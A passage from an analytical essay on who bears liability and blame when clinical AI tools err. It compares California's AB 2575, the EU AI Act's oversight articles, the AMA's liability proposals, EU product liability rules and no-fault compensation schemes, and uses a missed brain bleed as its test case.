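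The provision would also not have protected the radiologist from being found negligent. A developer that could no longer escape liability entirely would have had good reason to argue that the radiologist was mostly at fault. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* described the bill as preventing companies from scapegoating a health worker as a defence against liability. The bill would have stopped companies from using that accusation as a complete defence, but a jury could still have considered it when deciding whether to reduce the company's share of the fault. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

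### The dispute over discipline

Most of the public argument concerned the other part of the bill. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, Liz Ortega, the assembly member who wrote the bill, said nurses were in a double bind because they got blamed if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it. The final text covered both situations by barring employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an output. In that respect AB 2575 was fairer than the federal bill, which protects only the override. But the word "solely" made it weaker, because an employer with an additional reason for the discipline could argue that the override was not the sole basis. The federal bill requires only that the override contributed.

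Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except for any procedure that required them to accept the AI's output or forbade them to override it. This exception would have helped Hart if the protocol simply told him to obey the alert. It might not have helped him if the protocol was an ordinary sepsis protocol that the alert happened to trigger, and hospitals would presumably have preferred to describe their rules that way.

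Hospitals objected that they would be unable to deal with dangerous mistakes. In the California Hospital Association's letter *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition that included physicians' groups and insurers warned that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override, and that a hospital could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline. The coalition sent the letter on 18 August, before the last three rounds of amendments. After the veto, the association's *Bill Tracker* still described the bill as prohibiting action against a worker even when a patient was harmed.

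That description overstates the final text, which left employers free to act on a failure to meet the standard of care. But part of the worry remains, because the same act can be both careless treatment and an override of the AI. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert without examining the patient, and the patient dies. The hospital says it suspended her for careless treatment, and she says it was for overriding the AI. Someone would have to decide which was the real reason, and hospitals had grounds to fear a long dispute each time.

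AB 2575 would have given that role to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles complaints about employers. Newsom objected to this in his veto message. By Bihorac's account, he thought the bill would require the commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The legislators had tried to avoid this by stating in the final text that the commissioner need not determine whether the worker had met the standard of care, and that the commissioner's finding would not settle any malpractice case or action against a licence.

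The governor had a point, since officials can't easily tell whether "she gave poor care" is a pretext without forming some view of the care. But officials who handle retaliation complaints often have to judge an employer's motive without being experts in the work. They could ask whether the hospital had suspended other nurses who neglected a patient when no AI was involved, or whether it had punished nurses whose overrides turned out to be correct. A medical or nursing board could advise them on the clinical questions. The objection seems a better reason to amend the bill than to abandon it.

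Newsom did not discuss the provision on superseding causes in his veto message, according to Bihorac, so the message does not show whether he would sign that provision on its own.

Making the nurses' case for the bill, Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a professional duty to speak up when they think something will not benefit the patient, and that they can't double-check tools whose inputs they don't know. Doctors were less united behind the bill, and the California Medical Association opposed it, possibly because many doctors run practices, so the bill would have regulated them as employers and deployers.

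California already forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about unsafe care, so National Nurses United overstated the effect of the veto when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that it gave hospitals "a green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. But a nurse who rejects an unsafe output without filing a complaint may not have that protection.

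Lawmakers had also dropped the bill's disclosure rules, which bear on Comsti's second point. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet from March, listed informing patients and workers about AI among the bill's aims. The June version, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would have required hospitals to give staff, on request, an inventory of their tools and a summary of each one's intended patients, known risks, training data and measured performance. Hospitals called the disclosure rules a paperwork burden, and the final text contained none of them. So even if Newsom had signed the bill, the radiologist could have rejected a low score without fear of the manager, but would have had no new way to learn that the tool misses bleeds near the base of the skull.

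### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

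A brain-bleed detector would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must certify. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

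Unusually for a law, Article 14 mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is probably not enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in Qazi's 2025 trial. Before selling a detector, a developer would do better to show how many planted errors radiologists catch when using its actual screen. Article 14 does not clearly require such a test, although its word "effectively" leaves room for a regulator to ask for one.

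Green's criticism applies to the Act, but less strongly than to the American exemption, because the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks and meet accuracy standards. Oversight is therefore not the only safeguard required before a tool can be used on patients. However, neither article forbids employers from punishing someone for an override. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report violations of the Act, but rejecting a score is not reporting a violation. Article 14 leaves other laws, such as the EU's rules on defective products, to determine who pays for harm.

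### Protection for overriding and blame for not overriding

The laws differ most in what they would do for a clinician after the decision:

| | Right to Override Act | AB 1979 | AB 2575, final text | Article 14, with Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a Senate committee | Takes effect January 2027 | Vetoed | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| Time | Override must be timely; no minimum time to check | Perhaps, as a "reasonable step" | Nothing | Only through the general duty of support |
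| Information | Training on limits and bias | Nothing specific; SB 503 informs the hospital | Dropped before the final text | Overseer must be able to understand limits |
| Competence | Training on when to override | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Competent, trained overseers |
| Safety from reprisal | Yes, for overriding | No express protection | Yes, for overriding or following | None for overriding |
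| Effect | Right to override, and a review of patterns | Professional retains judgement | Rules requiring deference don't bind | Overseer can disregard or reverse the output |
| Blame for not overriding | Not addressed | Not addressed | No complete defence for developers or hospitals | Not addressed |

The Right to Override Act and AB 2575 would both protect overriding, but neither is law. Only AB 2575 addressed blame for failing to override, and it did so by keeping developers and hospitals in the case rather than releasing the clinician from it. The two measures lawmakers have adopted, AB 1979 and Article 14, don't directly protect overriding or address blame for failing to override. They require that a clinician be able to exercise judgement, which is worth having, but they leave open what happens to a clinician who does or doesn't exercise it.

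The provisions on hospitals' duties may be the most useful to the radiologist who cleared the borderline bleed. If the rota allowed 40 seconds a scan, or nobody had passed on the developer's warning, a lawyer could cite AB 1979 or Article 26 to argue that the hospital had failed first. That would not excuse a radiologist who had time to look and didn't, but it would give the family a reason to question the person who wrote the rota.

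## Other ways to divide responsibility

Override laws keep the clinician at the centre of the decision and mostly change the conditions under which it is made. Other proposals move some of the responsibility to developers, hospitals or insurers, or change what the AI does. The borderline bleed is a good test case for these proposals because the AI was wrong, the radiologist followed it after a careful look, and nobody seems to be at fault.

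A harmed patient's family may want someone to blame, someone to explain what happened, or money to live on. A proposal for dividing responsibility can provide one of these without the others.

### A duty of care for developers

Regulators can end the careers of doctors and nurses, but software developers have no comparable regulator, even when their products are meant to change what doctors do. Smith and colleagues argue that a company that sets out to influence a patient's treatment takes on a duty of care to that patient, much like the clinician's. They would hold the company responsible for harm if it acted freely and a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm.

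A company freely chooses to sell medical software, but a clinician may have less freedom in deciding whether to use it. Smith and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys a tool because NICE has said doctors may use it, an insurer that expects clinicians to use it, and a patient who asks for it.

A developer can foresee that an opaque tool will sometimes be wrong and that a clinician will sometimes not notice, although foreseeability looks harder to establish when nobody can predict which patient the tool will fail. Smith and colleagues give the example of a system, never used on patients, that predicted which people with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The system therefore learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. A busy doctor who trusted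 it might have sent an asthmatic patient home. Both the doctor and the developer should have known better, and Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly share responsibility.

Smith and colleagues think a developer fulfills only some of its responsibility by warning users to check every output. The developer sells the tool as able to find things clinicians can't, so it is in a poor position to rely on clinicians to find what the tool missed.

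One proposal is for developers, clinicians and hospitals to agree on criteria for dividing responsibility before anyone uses an AI tool, and then to apply those criteria to each incident. The company that developed the tool would bear its share of responsibility as a group, since nobody could work out which programmer's contribution had led to a bad output.

Under such an agreement, the family of the patient with the borderline bleed could question a developer that had already accepted a duty to the patient. They are less likely to be able to blame the developer, because it foresaw misses, measured them and published the rate. Smith and colleagues accept that a developer who takes foreseeable risks seriously may be protected when one of those risks causes harm anyway. If the company had known that its tool did badly on bleeds near the base of the skull and said nothing, it would have breached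 its duty and deserved blame. The duty of care therefore makes it possible to blame a careless developer, but it leaves no one to blame when everyone took care.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, start from a case in which there may be no one to blame. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI is highly confident that it is benign. The AI is more accurate than the radiologist and has been right in several earlier disagreements. The radiologist defers to the AI and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer.

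Lang and colleagues think that some of the responsibility for this death belongs to nobody, and that the people involved should voluntarily take it on. They call this "responsibilization", and they divide the work by role:

- The developers and their company try to anticipate which patients the tool will fail, and to prevent an error from happening again.
- The hospital and its staff explain the decision to the patient or family, and make amends for the harm.

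In practice, the radiologist would apologize to the patient and explain that relying on a technology that rarely makes mistakes had caused grave harm. The hospital might help with the family's financial losses even if it didn't regard the error as malpractice. The company would use the case to improve the tool.

Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to argue that people should take responsibility for the AI's errors even if they aren't to blame. A supererogatory act is one that goes beyond duty, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. Someone who stays outside has normally done nothing wrong. In a forced case, failing to do the admirable thing is wrong, though nobody may blame the person for it. Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong to refuse responsibility for the AI's errors because everyone involved chose to use an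 opaque tool and knew, or should have known, that it would make some errors nobody could explain.

That reason seems to support a stronger conclusion, that developers and hospitals who knowingly accept a tool's errors for the sake of its benefits have an ordinary duty to deal with the consequences. A company that blasts rock near a village owes the villagers for cracked walls even if it took every precaution, and nobody thinks it heroic to pay. If dealing with the consequences counts as heroism, a company that refuses can also reply that nobody may blame it.

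The apology also needs careful wording. In Lang and colleagues' script, the radiologist apologises for failing in their responsibility to the patient. The radiologist who cleared the borderline scan can truthfully say that the report was theirs and that they are sorry, but "I failed you" implies a fault that may not exist. Doctors may also fear that a lawyer will use the apology against them. Lang and colleagues reply that a tool that reduces errors should reduce a clinician's legal risk overall. In England, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, so the fear may be exaggerated there.

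### Whether sharing weakens care

People who share responsibility may each do less. In Liu and Wu's trial, doctors who were told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were somewhat less accurate than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance.

But a doctor who is told that responsibility is shared equally still doesn't know what to do. Lang and colleagues divide up tasks instead, so the radiologist can't leave the scan to the developer. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't become careless with the scalpel because an anaesthetist is responsible for the patient's breathing. Dividing tasks this way might work better than telling doctors that they bear half the responsibility for everything, but Liu and Wu didn't test it.

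Sharing responsibility can also lead the parties to blame one another. Medical Brief quotes Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, who warns that this may happen in lawsuits over AI, and that the parties may already have shifted liability between themselves by contract. An agreement that states who checks what would make it harder to shift blame, if the patient's family can see it.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

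A legislature could place liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, instead of relying on companies to accept it voluntarily. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply has to bear its cost, that party has a reason to prevent future ones.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has long argued that physicians should not bear all the liability for clinical AI. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that it seemed misguided to place all the liability for a bad output on the end user, and pointed to developers, vendors and the organisations that buy the software. In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework assigns separate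 responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians can't be the barrier between AI and patient harm when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses, so a vendor with enough bargaining power can make a hospital pay for the vendor's errors. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to take advantage of a buyer's market by asking for indemnification, adequate insurance for the developer and exemption from the disclaimers in the developer's terms of use.

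In November the AMA went further. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that it called for federal and state laws with several parts:

- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
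- Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result from requiring the use of a particular product.

The AMA represents the physicians this law would protect, and a patients' association would probably have drafted it differently. The AMA's 2023 principles, published by Imaging Technology News, already included a commitment to limiting physicians' liability for AI. The association also wants physicians to remain in charge, and in June 2026 it adopted a policy that AI should assist rather than decide autonomously. Physicians would therefore keep authority over the decision but bear less of the liability for it. This is defensible because a physician can owe the family an explanation without being the right person to pay compensation.

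The protection depends on what counts as using a tool "as intended". Most developers say they intend clinicians to use their tools alongside independent judgement. If that is part of the intended use, a radiologist who gave too much weight to the score has misused the tool and loses the protection when it is needed. If independent judgement is not part of the intended use, the law might protect a doctor who followed a recommendation to give more fluid to a patient who was visibly overloaded with fluid. To avoid both of these bad results, a legislature would have to say how much checking a physician must do to be protected.

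Suppose the law protects the radiologist who cleared the borderline scan. If the hospital required its radiologists to use the tool, it would have to pay the family. If the radiologist chose to use it, the family could sue only the developer, and under ordinary American law they would have to prove a defect or carelessness. Insurance ensures that the developer can pay but doesn't make the claim easier to win, so the family might end up with nothing.

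The protection would also cover a physician who uses an AI, but not one who rejects its advice and turns out to be wrong. Mock jurors already judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged. A law that protected only physicians who follow the AI would make overriding it even riskier compared with following it.

Calabresi's test may not always favour physicians either. The radiologist was unsure about the scan, and telephoning a specialist may have been the cheapest way to prevent the death. If the hospital had no specialist on call at night, it was probably the party that could have prevented the death most cheaply.

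### The EU's new rules on defective software

The 1985 European directive on defective products, on which Britain based its Consumer Protection Act 1987, was written long before anyone sold diagnostic software. The EU replaced it in 2024 with Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Tools already in hospitals will generally stay under the old rules, although a substantial update may count as a new product. The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain.

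| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold without hardware | Unclear whether it is a product | A product |
| Updates and learning | Generally judged as it was when first supplied | Can count against the manufacturer while it still controls the software |
| Proof | The patient proves the defect, the damage and the link between them | The same, but courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or a link |

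The rules on proof matter most for opaque tools. If the family of the patient with the bleed sued, they would proceed roughly like this:

1. They present enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
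3. The court also presumes a defect if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely.
5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect a detector to find every bleed, especially if its miss rate is published, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect. Liability is strict in that the developer can't escape it by showing that it took care, but the developer doesn't have to pay every time the tool is wrong. The family's chances would be much better if the disclosed tests showed that the tool missed most bleeds near the base of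 the skull and that the published average had hidden this.

Under the directive, the radiologist's failure to override the tool would not reduce what the developer owes the family if the tool was defective. The directive is stronger in this respect than California's AB 2575, which would have let a jury divide the fault. The developer might still recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

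None of this makes the developer blameworthy, because the family doesn't have to prove wrongdoing. The disclosure rules may help more with answerability, since they can force a company to reveal what it knew about the tool, but only if the family goes to court. The directive doesn't cover services, so national law still governs claims against the radiologist. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

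### Would strict liability keep good tools out of hospitals?

If developers must pay for harm regardless of whether they were careless, they may decide not to sell a tool, even one that would save lives. Suppose, for example, that radiologists in a group of hospitals miss 40 bleeds a year without AI. With a new tool, they catch 20 of these but miss 5 others that they would have caught, because the tool's low scores reassure them. The number of missed bleeds falls from 40 to 25 a year.

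Even if developers had to pay for all the harm their tools caused, this one would pay for only 5 misses, because the other 20 would have happened anyway. The hospitals have 20 fewer misses of their own to pay for, so they could afford a higher price for the tool, and the developer could use the extra money to cover the 5 misses.

This works only if missed bleeds cost hospitals money. Many patients never sue, so a hospital may save little when its radiologists miss fewer bleeds. The developer would then pay for the harm its tool causes without earning much from the harm it prevents. This would be hardest for a small company with no record for an insurer to assess.

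So the objection has some force, but it is weaker against the directive than against a rule that made developers pay for every error. Under the directive, developers are liable only if the product is defective, and generally not if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The present arrangement may also deter clinicians from using good tools. Smith and colleagues argue that clinicians who bear all the responsibility for errors they can't detect would be justified in refusing to use the AI.

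### Hospitals, insurance pools and no-fault funds

The family might prefer to claim against the hospital without first proving that the radiologist was negligent. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a model of negligence based on the whole system might be better for patients and clinicians than the usual focus on one person. English law already allows some claims of this kind. In the borderline case, the hospital had tested the tool, so such a claim would probably fail unless the hospital had given radiologists no way to reach a specialist.

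Lawton and colleagues also consider a future in which the law treats an AI as a member of the clinical team. The hospital or developer that "employed" it would then be liable for its mistakes, as an employer is for a nurse's. A court would have to decide whether to compare the AI with a reasonable AI or a reasonable clinician. Even the second standard is ambiguous, because a general radiologist could reasonably have missed the borderline bleed, but a specialist should have seen it. A developer that asked for a lower standard than the clinician's would be admitting that its tool gives worse advice than the doctors could give themselves.

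Another possibility is to pool the risk instead of arguing about shares of fault. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for an insurance scheme that clinicians and developers would both pay into, with premiums based on an actuary's estimate of the risk. The pool would pay the family. Premiums that rose with a tool's error rate would also give developers a financial reason to improve it, whereas flat premiums would not.

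Some countries already compensate patients without determining who was at fault. In New Zealand, a public body pays for many injuries caused by medical treatment, and patients generally can't sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance covers injuries that an experienced specialist in the field would have avoided. It could well pay the family in the case of the borderline bleed, because a specialist should have seen it, without anyone having to show that the general radiologist was careless.

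Smith and colleagues argue that responsibility matters even if somebody compensates the patient. A lawsuit can harm a clinician who pays nothing, and a developer that faces no consequences has little reason to make its product safer than it must be to sell. A no-fault fund would largely spare clinicians the harm of lawsuits, but it may further weaken developers' incentive to improve safety unless it charges them or recovers money from those with defective tools.

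A payment also doesn't give the family an explanation. In New Zealand, they can seek one from a separate office, the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate complaints and report on whether a provider breached a patient's rights. But the commissioner investigates those who provide health services, so the radiologist and the hospital may have to answer questions while a software company abroad does not.

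### Predictions instead of recommendations

The proposals so far leave the AI's role unchanged. Lawton and colleagues think the usual design is part of the problem, because the clinician can only accept a recommendation or discard it and start again. They suggest the AI could instead predict the effect of each option. For a patient with diabetes, it might estimate future blood test results and the risk of a heart attack with and without insulin. The doctor and patient would discuss the estimates and decide together. In a more ambitious version, a language model would join the conversation, ask about the patient's worries and explain itself to both of them.

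A doctor who works this way combines information from several sources with what the patient wants, as doctors have always done. Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians to be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions that they understand and make themselves. Clinicians would also be better able to explain those decisions, for example by telling a patient "You wanted to avoid injections, and the predicted difference in risk was small" rather than "the computer recommended it".

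The predictions can still be wrong. If the model underestimates the risk of a heart attack for some ethnic groups, the doctor and patient may make a terrible decision even after discussing it well. Lawton and colleagues accept this, and would deal with wrong predictions through a reformed product liability law. Smith and colleagues are more sceptical, since a clinician who can't examine how an AI calculated a probability is in much the same position as one who can't examine how it reached a recommendation.

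The borderline bleed supports the sceptics, because the radiologist was misled even though the tool gave a score rather than an instruction. Lawton and colleagues point out that most radiology tools already provide information without completing the report. Offering more possibilities doesn't necessarily help either. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed GPT-4's errors far more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

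The tool could be more useful if it compared the hospital's options, perhaps by estimating the chance of serious harm if the patient went home and if the patient stayed six hours for a second scan. The emergency doctor could then ask the patient, who might well choose to wait. But if the patient went home and died, the hospital could be tempted to say that the patient had accepted the risk. That would be unfair if the estimate was wrong, because the patient had even less chance than the radiologist of noticing the error.

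### Taking the clinician out of the decision

People can be blamed for failing to override an AI only if they were able to override it. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state ran the trial under a programme that relaxes some rules for companies testing AI. It covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the AI would handle renewals in that class itself and refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

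Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance for its AI and said the policy held the system to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. An AI can't deserve blame or owe damages, so this can only mean the insurer pays when the company is liable for a decision that would have been malpractice if a doctor had made it. An injured patient can then sue a company that has insurance to pay damages, and doesn't need to sue a clinician.

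Renewals are a sensible place to start letting AI prescribe, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a patient who waits too long may run out. But if the AI renews a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, the family may blame the doctor who first prescribed it, as the person closest to the decision, even though that doctor may not know about the renewal.

The AMA opposes this way of using AI. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March cited Doctronic and called for the association to draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. In an op-ed about the trial, quoted in Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, AMA chief executive John Whyte wrote that patients must be able to trust that such technologies are "subject to meaningful oversight". Physicians have a professional interest in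 this question, but the worry is reasonable, because a doctor might notice that the patient looks unwell or has started taking something from another clinic.

A hospital could let a bleed detector clear low-scoring scans on terms similar to Doctronic's, though Doctronic doesn't read scans. In the borderline case, the tool would have cleared the scan by itself, so the radiologist would have had no part in the death, and the developer could no longer say that someone else made the final decision. The insurer would still ask what a competent doctor would have done. If its standard were a general radiologist, who could reasonably have missed the bleed, it could refuse to pay.

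Removing the radiologist would be better for patients only if radiologists introduced more errors than they corrected. It would be reckless with a tool that misses as many bleeds as the one at Singapore General Hospital.

### Who pays and who answers

Here is how the family of the patient with the borderline bleed would fare:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility agreed beforehand | Developer, hospital and clinician, in shares set by the agreement | Radiologist and hospital for the decision, developer for the tool |
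| The AMA's proposals | Hospital, if it required the tool; otherwise the developer, if the family can prove its case | Not settled, though the radiologist can still explain |
| EU product liability | Developer, if the tool was defective; otherwise nobody under this law | Developer, if a court orders disclosure |
| Hospital liability | Hospital, if its own systems failed | Hospital |
| Insurance pool or no-fault fund | The pool or fund, if the case meets its rules | Nobody, unless a separate body investigates |
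| AI that predicts the effects of options | As under existing law | Clinician, with better reasons to give |
| AI that decides alone | The developer's insurer, if the AI fell below the agreed standard | Developer |

The table has no column for blame because nobody is to blame under any of the arrangements. The radiologist, the hospital and the developer all acted reasonably, and changing who pays doesn't alter that. If the developer had hidden a weakness in the tool, it would deserve blame under every arrangement, but some arrangements would be much more likely to expose the weakness. A court can order the developer to disclose its tests, and a developer that has agreed to investigate errors would have to look for the cause. A fund that pays without investigating might never discover the weakness.

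A country could combine several of these arrangements. A fund could pay the family within months and then make a claim against the developer if the tool proved defective. The radiologist and the hospital could meet the family, and an investigator could question the developer. The fund would need the developer's test results and the hospital's record of what the tool had displayed, so someone would have to require developers and hospitals to keep them.
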